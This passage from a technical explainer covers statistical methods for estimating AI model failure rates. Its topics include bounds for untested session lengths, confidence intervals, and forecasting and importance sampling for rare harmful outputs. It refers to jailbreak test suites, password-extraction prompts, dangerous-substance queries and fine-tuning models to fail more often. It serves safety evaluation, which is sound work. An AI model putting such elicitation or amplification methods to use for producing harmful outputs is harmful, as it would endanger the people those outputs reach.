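Whether such a range is useful depends on the decision. This one would show that the model fails a limit of 0.2% and meets a limit of 5%, whatever the failure rate in region D. A limit of 1% falls inside the range, so the bounds can't show whether the model meets it. Huang objects that bounds of this kind tend to be extremely wide, especially when the omitted share is large. If region D were 30% of use, the range would be 30 points wide. The bounds also depend on the assumption that sessions in regions A, B and C fail as often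 in deployment as in the tests.

To narrow the range, the developer has to assume something about region D. The assumption can be much weaker than an outcome model.

### Limiting how fast the failure rate can change

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) studies how to predict the results of a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. If the old rule never took some actions for some people, the data have the same kind of gap as region D. The paper splits the quantity of interest into the contributions of covered and uncovered inputs, as before, and calls the first part identified because the data can determine it.

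In the example, the identified part is the 0.31 points. For the unidentified part, Khan and colleagues find the smallest and largest values possible under any function r that agrees with the data and meets a stated assumption. If the only assumption is that r lies between 0 and 1, these values are the Manski bounds.

Their main assumption is a Lipschitz condition, which says that the failure rate changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two inputs:

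|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × distance from x to x′

Suppose the developer measures distance in doublings of session length and sets L at 5 percentage points per doubling. The failure rate in tests was 2% at 32 steps, and region D is two doublings away. D's failure rate is therefore at most 2 + 2 × 5 = 12%. The lower limit is 0%, since 2 − 10 is negative. The overall rate then lies between 0.31% and 0.31 + 0.03 × 12 = 0.67%.

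Every tested length sets a ceiling in this way, and the lowest ceiling applies. The 16-step sessions only limit region D to 15.7%, and the 8-step sessions to 20.2%, so the 32-step sessions determine the answer. In general, for an uncovered input x:

- the highest possible rate is the smallest value of r(x′) + L × distance over all covered inputs x′, or 100% if that is lower
- the lowest possible rate is the largest value of r(x′) − L × distance, or 0% if that is higher

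Averaging these limits over the uncovered inputs, weighted by use, gives the bounds on the unidentified part. Untested inputs must also satisfy the condition with respect to one another, but Khan and colleagues show that these extra constraints never change the bounds. A limit derived through another untested input covers a distance at least as long as the direct one, so it is never tighter. They also prove that no method could give tighter bounds under the same assumption, even with unlimited data.

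They tested the method on two real datasets, creating the gaps artificially so that they could check the answers. One contained 1,299 records about yeast, each with one of four labels. The new decision rule guessed labels at random with probabilities from a fitted model, and the old rule did the same but never guessed a label with a probability below 5%. They drew samples of different sizes and counted how often the range came within 0.01 of containing the true success rate.

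| Assumption | 1,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 41% | 0% |
| L = 5 | 71% | 98% |
| Manski bounds | 75% | 99% |

With L = 1, the function fitted to the larger samples was steeper than the assumption allowed, so no valid bounds existed. The other two rows show a different problem. The Manski assumption was true by construction, but with 1,000 records the range still missed the answer a quarter of the time because it does not account for sampling error in the identified part.

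The other dataset recorded which randomly chosen articles Yahoo featured on its front page and whether visitors clicked. Khan and colleagues discarded records to imitate a site that showed some visitors only the more promising articles, then estimated what the click rate would be if more of those visitors saw the full selection. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of the records fell in the gap. An outcome model overestimated the click rate. With L = 1, the Lipschitz ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the Manski ranges. With larger values of L, they consistently overlapped the confidence interval from the complete random data.

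This is good evidence for gaps next to the data. In the Yahoo test, the gap covered at most a quarter of the scale of one visitor feature, with data on both sides of the cut-off. Region D is much further from the tests.

A developer could also assume that the failure rate never falls as sessions get longer (monotonicity). Region D's rate is then at least the 2% found at 32 steps, which raises the lower end of the overall range from 0.31% to 0.37%. The upper end stays at 3.31%, because the developer has no tests of sessions longer than region D's. Adding the limit of 5 points per doubling gives a range of 0.37% to 0.67%. Monotonicity could be wrong if, for example, the people who run very long sessions are experts who write clearer instructions.

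*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) applied both assumptions to real peer-review data. Some computer science conferences assign reviewers partly at random to deter collusion, which lets researchers estimate how other assignment rules would have performed. But some reviewers had no chance of being assigned certain papers. For these pairs, the study assumed either that a better match produces a review at least as good, or that similar pairs produce reviews of similar quality. Both assumptions narrowed the ranges of the estimates considerably. At a workshop with 95 papers and a conference with 8,450, giving more weight to the similarity between a paper and the reviewer's own work appeared to improve review quality. However, the study judged quality by the reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence, which is a weak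 measure.

Saveski and colleagues also had missing reviews, and how they handled them applies directly to AI tests. If a reviewer submitted nothing, they assumed the reason was unrelated to the match and filled in the average, but if a reviewer submitted only some reviews, they used bounds. Suppose another ten sessions in region B had timed out before anyone could grade them. If a power cut stopped them all, the developer can reasonably ignore them. If they timed out one by one, they may have been going wrong, and counting all ten as failures would raise the upper end of the overall range by about 0.2 points.

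### Choosing the distance and the limit

In the region B tests, the failure rate rose by 0.5 points from 8 to 16 steps and by 1.33 points from 16 to 32. If those rates are accurate, L must be at least 1.33 points per doubling.

| Limit on the change per doubling | Highest rate in D | Range for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 points (the steepest rise in the tests) | 4.7% | 0.31% to 0.45% |
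| 5 points | 12% | 0.31% to 0.67% |
| 10.5 points | 23% | 0.31% to 1.00% |
| 49 points or more | 100% | 0.31% to 3.31% |

Using the observed minimum as the limit would be a mistake. Even the constant-risk model from the previous section, in which nothing changes as a session goes on, predicts 4.9% for region D, which breaks the limit in the first row. Its failure rate rises by only 0.6 points between 16 and 32 steps but by 2.4 points between 64 and 128. The logistic model predicts 19%, so a developer who chooses a limit of 5 points rejects that model even though the tests do not rule it out.

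The ceiling also depends on how the developer measures distance. If the developer counts steps instead of doublings, the steepest rise in the tests is 0.083 points per step. Region D is 96 steps away, so its ceiling is 10%, compared with 4.7% when the developer applies the same rule to doublings. The tests don't show which scale is right.

Khan and colleagues warn that some kinds of feature have no useful distance. With a very large number of features, most inputs are far apart and the bounds become loose. With categories such as languages, the simplest measure counts two inputs as the same or different, so the limit has to allow for the largest difference between any two languages. The bounds may then be little better than Manski's.

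The data can show that L is too small but not that it is large enough, because the failure rate could rise more steeply after 32 steps without changing any test result.

Khan and colleagues therefore advise against choosing L in advance. They suggest starting from the decision and asking how smooth the function would have to be to support it. For one rule in the Yahoo data, a site that required a click rate of at least 4.5% could be sure of reaching it if L was at most 0.5. People who know the product can then argue about whether an L that small is plausible.

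### A worst-case interval for the untested part

The 12% ceiling assumes that the true failure rate at 32 steps is 2%, but that estimate comes from two failures in 100 tests. An exact 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Ma, Huang and Namkoong make this criticism of Khan and colleagues' method, whose guarantees can weaken when the fitted rates are wrong.

Their own method applies ordinary statistical inference to the covered inputs and a more cautious interval to the rest. The cautious interval allows for both noise in the tests that the estimate relies on and worst-case bias, the largest error that any function obeying the Lipschitz condition could cause. The method weights the tested inputs to make the interval as short as possible. Relying only on the nearest tests keeps the bias low but leaves more noise, while including more distant tests reduces the noise but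 adds bias.

For region D, a simple version uses only the 32-step tests. The estimate is 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 points and a worst-case bias of 10 points if L is 5. To get 95% confidence overall, Ma, Huang and Namkoong calculate one interval for region D and one for the covered regions, each at the 97.5% level, and add their endpoints. Region D's rate could then be as high as 2 + 10 + 1.96 × 1.4 = 14.7%, which adds 0.44 points to the overall rate. The covered regions contribute at most 0.31 + 2.24 × 0.15 = 0.65 points. The combined upper limit is about 1.1%, compared with 0.67% before accounting for sampling error.

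They also use the method in reverse, raising L until the interval no longer supports the finding. A finding that the overall rate is below 1% holds for L up to about 3.5 points per doubling. To judge whether such a value is plausible, they calculate the slopes between pairs of covered inputs and look at the high percentiles. Region B has only three tested lengths, so the developer has three slopes, the steepest of which is 1.33.

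In the simulation described earlier, where trimmed intervals moved away from the true value, the 80th to 95th percentiles corresponded to values of L from about 5 to 14. Near L = 5, the worst-case interval could understate the uncertainty. At L = 14, the worst-case interval reliably contained the effect in the omitted group, and the combined interval did the same for the overall effect. Applying the worst-case method to the whole dataset gave much wider intervals. In the data on unemployed workers, with L at the 95th percentile, the worst-case interval contained the omitted group's effect in all 100 runs at each level of overlap.

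Full coverage from a 95% interval suggests that it was wider than necessary, which is acceptable for the sake of safety. The results are less reassuring about the choice of L. The 95th percentile was high enough in two datasets, but a product that starts to summarise sessions after 64 steps, as in the earlier example, could easily exceed it. The method also assumes normally distributed noise, which poorly describes two failures in 100 pass/fail tests.

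### How bad region D would have to be

A developer with a release limit doesn't need to choose L at all. Suppose the limit is an overall failure rate of 1%. The covered regions use up 0.31 points, which leaves 0.69 for region D:

break-even rate = (1% − 0.31%) / 3% = 23%

Ignoring sampling error, the model exceeds the limit only if more than 23% of the sessions in region D fail. Finding this threshold is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, which shows how a conclusion changes as an untestable assumption varies. People who disagree about how risky long sessions are can still agree on the threshold. All three outcome models predicted failure rates below 23%, but the logistic model predicted 19%, with an interval that went up to 88%.

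Is 23% a lot? Huang answers this kind of question by comparing the missing group with groups in the data. Her formula deals with treatment effects, such as extra earnings, which have no natural maximum, so she expresses the missing group's difference as a share of the total variation in the effect. Let p be the omitted share of the population, V the variance of the effect across the population, and R² the fraction of that variance that comes from the difference between omitted and included people. Then:

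error from the omission = √(R² × V × p / (1 − p))

The formula follows from the earlier result that the error equals p times the gap between the two groups. The part of the variance due to that gap is gap² × p × (1 − p), and setting this equal to R² × V gives the gap. V is partly unknown, because nobody has observed the omitted people. Huang suggests first assuming that effects vary as much among them as among everyone else, and then trying other values.

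Huang applied this to the cash grants in Uganda. The estimated effects for the wider population were 207 extra hours of vocational training and 7,220 Ugandan shillings of extra earnings. One of her summary measures sets p and R² equal and finds the value that would reduce the estimate to zero. It was 0.37 for training and 0.18 for earnings, so the earnings result is more fragile. (Its standard error was also nearly as large as the estimate.)

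Her benchmarks are easier to interpret. Leaving out a group as large and distinctive as people under 18 would cause an error of 193 hours in the estimated effect on training, almost the entire estimate. For earnings, the same omission would cause an error about five times the estimate. Leaving out a group like people with more than 12 years of education would change the training estimate by only 10 hours.

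For a failure rate, the developer can compare the gaps directly. Region C fails 2% of the time and regions A and B together fail 0.19% of the time, a gap of 1.8 points. If region D differed from the covered regions by the same amount, it would fail about 2.1% of the time and the overall rate would be 0.37%. For the overall rate to reach the 1% limit, region D's gap would have to be 12.5 times as large as region C's. This is somewhat reassuring, but region C's rate is based on a single failure, and the effect of language is an imperfect guide to the effect of session length. Benchmarks are also available only for groups that someone chose to test.

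Lu and Basu instead describe each poorly covered group by a multiple of a known figure. In the three-group division described earlier, let k₁ be the multiple for the uncovered group and k₂ the multiple for the thinly covered one:

overall effect = (k₁ × uncovered share + k₂ × thinly covered share + well-covered share) × well-covered effect

In Lu and Basu's study of opioid treatments, patients in the well-covered 90% were 24.9 percentage points more likely to complete treatment with methadone than with the alternative. The researchers varied both multiples from −4 to 4, and the overall effect stayed significantly above zero. A multiple of −4 means an effect of −99.6 points, close to the mathematical minimum of −100, so the conclusion would hold even under Manski bounds.

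The medical study's range would be far too narrow for rare failures. In the running example, region C's observed rate is already more than ten times that of regions A and B, and region D would reach the break-even point at a multiple of about 122. A developer who set both multiples to 4 would be testing very mild assumptions, and the resulting overall rate of only 0.25% would look safe.

Lu and Basu's other version applies the multiples to a model's predictions for the poorly covered groups, which suits rare failures better. The constant-risk model predicts a failure rate of 4.9% for region D, so the limit holds unless the true rate is more than 4.7 times that. The logistic model predicts a rate about four times as high as the constant-risk model does, which suggests that an error of that size is possible.

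### Adding sampling error to the range

The ranges so far describe the uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited tests of the covered regions. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty from having only 5,050 tests. A reader needs an interval that includes both kinds of uncertainty.

*Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Imbens and Manski, 2004) shows that a 95% confidence interval meant to contain the true rate, and not the entire range, can extend 1.645 standard errors beyond each end of the range instead of the usual 1.96. The true rate can be close to at most one end. If it is near the top, there is almost no chance that the interval's lower end will be above it, so the whole 5% risk of error can go to the upper end. The multiplier for a one-sided risk of 5% is 1.645.

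With a limit of 5 points per doubling, the range is 0.31% to 0.67% and the standard error is 0.15 points. The interval is:

0.31 − 1.645 × 0.15 = 0.06%, to 0.67 + 1.645 × 0.15 = 0.92%

With a multiplier of 1.96, the interval would be 0.02% to 0.96%. Including the noise in the 2% rate at 32 steps raises the upper end from 0.92% to about 0.94%.

The shorter multiplier fails when the gap is very small. If region D were a tiny share of use, the true rate would be close to both ends at once, and an interval with a multiplier of 1.645 would contain it only about 90% of the time. It would also be shorter than the ordinary interval for a test suite with no gap at all, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier c depend on the width of the range:

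Φ(c + width / standard error) − Φ(−c) = 0.95

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) explains, c is about 1.645 when the ends are far apart and 1.96 when they coincide. In the example, the width is 2.4 standard errors, which is large enough for c to be about 1.645.

This interval has become a standard tool, according to *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026). However, *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) found that the general version relies on an unstated assumption that the width of the bounds can be estimated unusually precisely, and proposed an alternative. Manski bounds avoid this problem when the developer knows region D's share of use, because their width then doesn't have to be estimated.

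Khan and colleagues warn that the interval may not work for Lipschitz bounds in general. Estimating a whole failure curve takes far more data than estimating an average, and the errors shrink too slowly for the usual formulas to apply. The running example avoids this problem because one group of 100 tests sets the ceiling.

The normal approximation is the more serious problem. Most of the variance comes from region C, which had one failure in 50 tests. A normal 95% interval for its failure rate would run from −1.9% to 5.9%, compared with 0.05% to 10.6% for the exact interval given earlier. The normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit, the one that matters for safety, is much too low.

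A Bayesian calculation handles small counts better. The developer gives each tested region's failure rate a prior distribution, updates it with the test results, and adds up the regions' contributions. With the Jeffreys prior, a common default for pass/fail data, the covered regions contribute between about 0.18 and 0.73 points, with a 5% probability that their contribution is below this range and a 5% probability that it is above. A more conservative option is to calculate exact limits for each region, strict enough that all three hold at once, and add them.

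| Treatment of sampling error | D between 0% and 12% | D between 0% and 100% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31% to 0.67% | 0.31% to 3.31% |
| Normal approximation | 0.06% to 0.92% | 0.06% to 3.56% |
| Bayesian, for the tested regions | 0.18% to 1.09% | 0.18% to 3.73% |
| Exact limits for each region | 0.05% to 1.6% | 0.05% to 4.2% |

The figures in the middle column assume the 12% ceiling is correct. With a release limit of 1%, the model would pass under the normal approximation and fail under the other two methods. The Bayesian result depends somewhat on the prior, and a uniform prior would raise its upper end from 1.09% to about 1.2%. Because region C had only one failure, no method can avoid this kind of dependence, and the developer should not rely on the 0.92% figure.

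Allowing for sampling error also lowers the break-even rate. If the covered regions contribute 0.56 points, the upper end under the normal approximation, the break-even rate for region D falls from 23% to 15%. With the Bayesian figure of 0.73 points, it falls to 9%, well below the logistic model's prediction. Under the exact confidence limits, the covered regions could contribute more than 1 point by themselves, so the developer could not show that the model meets the limit even if it never failed in region D.

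The shares of use are estimates too. If the developer found 30 long sessions in a sample of 1,000 usage records, a 95% interval for region D's share would run from 2.0% to 4.3%. At 4.3%, the top of the Manski range rises from 3.31% to about 4.6%, and the top of the range with the 12% ceiling rises from 0.67% to 0.82%. With 100,000 records, this sampling error would almost disappear, but a larger sample of past use can't show how people will use the model next year. If region D grew to 10% of use, the range with the 12% ceiling would run from 0.29% to 1.5%. Reporting that as a separate scenario is clearer than including it in the interval.

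### A bound or a prior

The developer could also give region D's failure rate a prior distribution, as in the calculation for the tested regions. This gives a single probability that the overall rate exceeds the limit, which bounds can't provide. A range of 0.31% to 3.31% does not mean that its values are equally likely, or that the middle is the best guess.

Region D has no tests to update the prior. Suppose one analyst expects about 5% of long sessions to fail and uses a Beta(1, 19) distribution, while another expects 20% and uses Beta(1, 4). These averages are close to the predictions of the constant-risk and logistic models. Using the same 5,050 test results and holding the covered contribution at 0.31 points, the first analyst finds a 0.7% probability that the overall rate exceeds 1%, and the second finds 35%. More tests of short sessions would not bring them closer together unless they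 agreed on a model that links short sessions to long ones.

A prior therefore suits a developer making an internal decision, such as whether to build software for longer tests. The developer has to weigh costs against probabilities and can draw on experience with earlier models. If the prior is poor, much of the resulting harm falls on the developer.

An outside auditor or regulator has good reason to prefer bounds and a break-even rate to a prior, because the developer benefits from an optimistic prior and an outsider may have no evidence to challenge it with. A developer can also manipulate bounds through the choice of L, but the Manski range has no such parameter to choose, and the break-even rate leaves the judgment about region D to the reader. If the developer wants to present a prior, it should also show the result under a more pessimistic one. In this example, raising the prior's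 average from 5% to 20% makes the probability of exceeding the limit about 50 times as high.

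## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the tests

Suppose the developer in the running example also worries about a rarer and more serious failure, in which the model reveals one user's confidential data to another. None of the 5,050 tests produced such a leak. But region D (sessions of about 128 steps) had no tests, and the leak rate in the other three regions may be too low for 5,050 tests to reveal.

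These two gaps are easy to confuse because the record contains no leaks in both cases, but more testing affects them very differently. The table gives the highest leak rate that is still plausible in each region, first with the existing tests and then with ten times as many from the same test software.

| Region | Tests | Leaks | 95% upper limit | Limit with ten times the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
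| A: ordinary chat | 4,000 | 0 | 0.075% | 0.0075% |
| B: tool sessions of 8 to 32 steps | 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.030% |
| C: rarely tested languages | 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 0.60% |
| D: sessions of about 128 steps | 0 | none observed | 100% | 100% |

More draws from the same distribution lower the limits for A, B and C roughly in inverse proportion to the number of tests, but they don't lower the limit for D, because that distribution produces no inputs from D. Pooling the regions hides the lack of tests in D. Zero leaks in 5,050 tests gives an upper limit of 0.06%, but that limit applies only to the mix of inputs in the tests. Leaks in D alone could add up to 3 percentage points to the deployment-wide rate.

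### What a clean result rules out

If the true failure rate is p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this upper limit is very close to 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero failures in 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Zero failures in 2,100, the size of the largest of eight test suites Kaur examined, gives 0.14%.

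Kaur also calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every test:

| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

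A model that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass all 520 tests more often than not. Passing them all is therefore good evidence against a common failure but very weak evidence against a rare one. That result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A developer who halved an already low failure rate could not demonstrate the improvement by passing these tests.

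### Prompts that share a template

Those figures assume independent tests. In one of Kaur's examples, each template has 25 prompts, and the correlation between their results is 0.1. The correction for shared templates described earlier then reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that is about 153, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate when no test fails from 0.57% to about 2%.

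Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate here, since it comes from a formula for the variance of an average. A more careful method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and applies that rate to all of the template's prompts. With the same inputs, the upper limit is about 1.2%, and a model with a 1% failure rate passes with no failures about 8% of the time instead of 0.5%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because all the results are the same, and so has to take the value from an earlier run or assume a high one.

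Manual attacks are an extreme case. If an expert sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last response, Kaur counts them as one trial. Counting them as 100 would make the upper limit on the failure rate far too low.

### Forecasting from how close the model came

A pass/fail result doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Two prompts may both pass, even though the model would fail on one once in 100 attempts and on the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to forecast failures that never occurred in the tests.

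They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour when someone sends that query once. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling many outputs. If the behaviour consists of one specific output, the model's own token probabilities give the answer without any sampling. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Find the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries.
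2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for queries closer to failure.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. This is roughly 1/m for the top score, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = a × score + b.
5. To forecast the highest score among n deployment queries, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b) / a. Then convert the score back to a probability.

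With this score, a straight line means that if p is 10^−k, k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−6. Here k has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 for 10,000 queries, about 10^−3.4 for 100,000, and about 10^−2.5, or 0.3%, for a million.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The highest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the line. The line is still an assumption, because Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how language models improve during training.

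The tests of the method covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 substances. For two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, the method used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The method fitted a line to the top ten scores, while the comparison method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p.

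| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error, riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Mean log error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Mean log error, chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The line's forecasts of the riskiest query were within that factor 72% of the time. Since the mean log error was 1.7, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they could badly mislead a developer who needs to tell one in a million from one in a billion. With larger evaluation sets, the mean log error fell from 2.0 at 100 queries to 1.3 at 1,000.

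Most of these experiments counted only one exact output as a failure, which understates how often a model gives dangerous help, since the same help can be worded differently. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The mean log error was 0.17, though they excluded substances that had already shown a high risk in the first 100 queries.

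The elicitation probability of the riskiest query differs from the deployment-wide failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all use. The chance of at least one failure is more closely related to this average. If the average is one in a million, a million independent uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

### What happens when region D is missing

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and leave other cases to later work. Suppose the forecast of 0.3% for a million queries came only from tests of regions A, B and C. About 30,000 of the million deployed sessions would fall in region D. If some of those had an elicitation probability of 10%, the forecast would be more than 30 times too low, even if the ten points lay perfectly on the line.

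*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits this error into random noise, curvature in the true relationship, and the effect of rare kinds of input missing from the evaluation set. The missing inputs always lower the forecast. Noise usually raises it, because the fit treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, when on a logarithmic scale such a score is rarer than that on average. This upward bias from noise may help explain why only 34% of the earlier forecasts were too low.

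An evaluator shouldn't rely on that margin. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability, across deployment prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, even though the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same collection. Another experiment used prompts designed to extract a password that the model had been told to keep secret. When the evaluation set contained only the mildest family of prompts and deployment contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of queries can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

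They address this by fine-tuning the model to make the line more accurate. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, with or without the mismatch in prompts. But the training used samples from the deployment distribution, and the developer in the running example can't run any sessions from region D.

### Sampling rare outputs and reweighting them

Both the forecast and a direct estimate of the failure rate need elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to measure when they are low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model answered each request once with its most likely output, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%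 of them.

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing outputs from an amplified copy, a modified version of the model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it. For a prompt c:

failure rate on c = average over outputs x from the amplified copy of [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] × h(x)

Here p and q are the probabilities of the output under the original model and the amplified copy, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is the same identity that was used earlier to weight inputs, but here it is applied to outputs.

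Suppose that for one prompt the model can leak a confidential record by quoting it or by summarising it.

| Leak | Original model | Amplified copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the record | 0.002% | 4% | 0.0005 |
| Summarises the record | 0.008% | 16% | 0.0005 |

About 100 of 500 outputs from the amplified copy are leaks, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%, which matches the true rate. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. The developer would need about 1.25 million outputs from the original model to get the same precision, and a sample of only 500 would contain no leaks 95% of the time.

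Now suppose that the amplified copy still quotes the record 4% of the time but summarises it only 0.001% of the time. A batch of 500 outputs almost always contains no summaries, so the estimate is about 0.002%, which is five times too low. About once in 200 batches, one summary appears with a weight of 8, and the estimate jumps to 1.6%, which is 160 times too high. The average over all batches is still correct, but no single batch gives a useful estimate, even though a typical batch looks precise.

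Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, express this trade-off in a formula. If s is the share of amplified outputs that fail and N is the number of outputs, then:

(standard error / failure rate)² = (1 − s + mismatch) / (s × N)

The mismatch is zero if the amplified copy produces the forms of failure in the same proportions as the original model. In the second version of the example, the mismatch is about 2,560, which makes the standard error 11 times the failure rate. Raising s is therefore not enough. This is a positivity problem among outputs, and the evaluator may not notice it because the batch is missing the forms of failure that cause it.

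### Accuracy and savings in the 2026 studies

Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their reference counts used 10,000 samples per request. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many samples would contain only one failure on average, so the comparison is noisy for the rarest cases. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, report a similar reduction in samples for rare harmful behaviours in Qwen 3 4B.

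Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimated how often a fine-tuned model writes insecure code. Their main method is to measure the failure rate of an amplified copy, estimate how fast that rate changes with the degree of amplification, and extend the trend back to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts. They could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with around 1,000 graded outputs, where direct counting can need hundreds of thousands. The method also needs several thousand ungraded outputs, so it reduces grading more than it reduces running the model.

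Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same outputs, which let them compare the two approaches. Reweighting worked well for short pieces of code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions, some forms of failure never appeared in the amplified batch, and reweighting could be wrong by a factor of 10 or more in either direction. In one case reweighting gave about 1.3% of the true count, while extending the trend gave 131%. Extending the trend was also wrong at times, including one estimate that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high. An evaluator can compute both estimates from one batch, and a large disagreement between them is a useful warning.

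Yang and colleagues estimated the rarest events, some as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method needed over 800 times less computing than direct sampling, even counting the computing used to train the amplified copy. With 128 outputs per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 15 of the truth. Most of these events were the appearance of a particular word in a passage of at most 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a small model. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately. Real harms can take many more forms, so the savings may be smaller for them.

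For commoner events, the training cost outweighs the savings. The table shows results for three words appearing in a given order.

| Probability of the event | Reduction in samples | Reduction in total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 12 times | none: about 60 times more computing |
| 1 in 9,700 | 113 times | none: over twice as much computing |
| 1 in 33,000 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

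The developer would probably do better to run more tests for region A's ordinary failures, which occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000, but amplification could be worthwhile for leaks.

The grader's mistakes carry over into the estimates from all of these methods. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the estimated leak rate will be near 0.1% even if the model never leaks. Reweighting will reproduce that figure because it estimates how often the grader flags an output. The methods also need the model's token probabilities, and some need its weights, which outside auditors often can't get.

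### Rates for given prompts

Importance sampling over outputs estimates the failure rate for one prompt at a time. That rate may not hold even when the same question is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make the request more effective. For one request, the estimated failure rate for the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording.

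To get a deployment-wide rate, the developer has to average the rates over a sample of deployment prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 in region A leaks data 10% of the time and the others never do, so the region's leak rate is 0.01%. A developer who measured each prompt's leak rate exactly for 200 prompts would have an 82% chance of missing every risky one and estimating a rate of zero. With 4,000 prompts, the developer would find about four risky ones, and the standard error would be about half the estimate. Even then, the number of prompts limits the precision, though this is better than running each of the 4,000 prompts once, which would show no leaks 67% of the time.

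Angell and colleagues accurately forecast the risk on unseen queries from measured ones. However, they randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into measured and unseen queries, so most unseen queries closely resembled measured ones. Their results are therefore little evidence of how accurate the forecasts would be for a new kind of request.

An evaluator can also use importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes drawing inputs from a distribution that favours those most likely to produce the behaviour, then reweighting the results to correct for that preference. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to maths problems whose names and numbers could be changed to give about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered heavily, and for one model and problem, 82% involved the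 fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such inputs reduced the number of runs needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156 compared with uniform sampling.

That search worked because the templates defined every possible input in advance. The estimate is unbiased only if the new distribution can produce every input on which the model might fail, so Kim and colleagues mixed in some of the original distribution as a safeguard. A developer has no list of every possible deployment input, and a search through the existing tests can't cover sessions of 128 steps.

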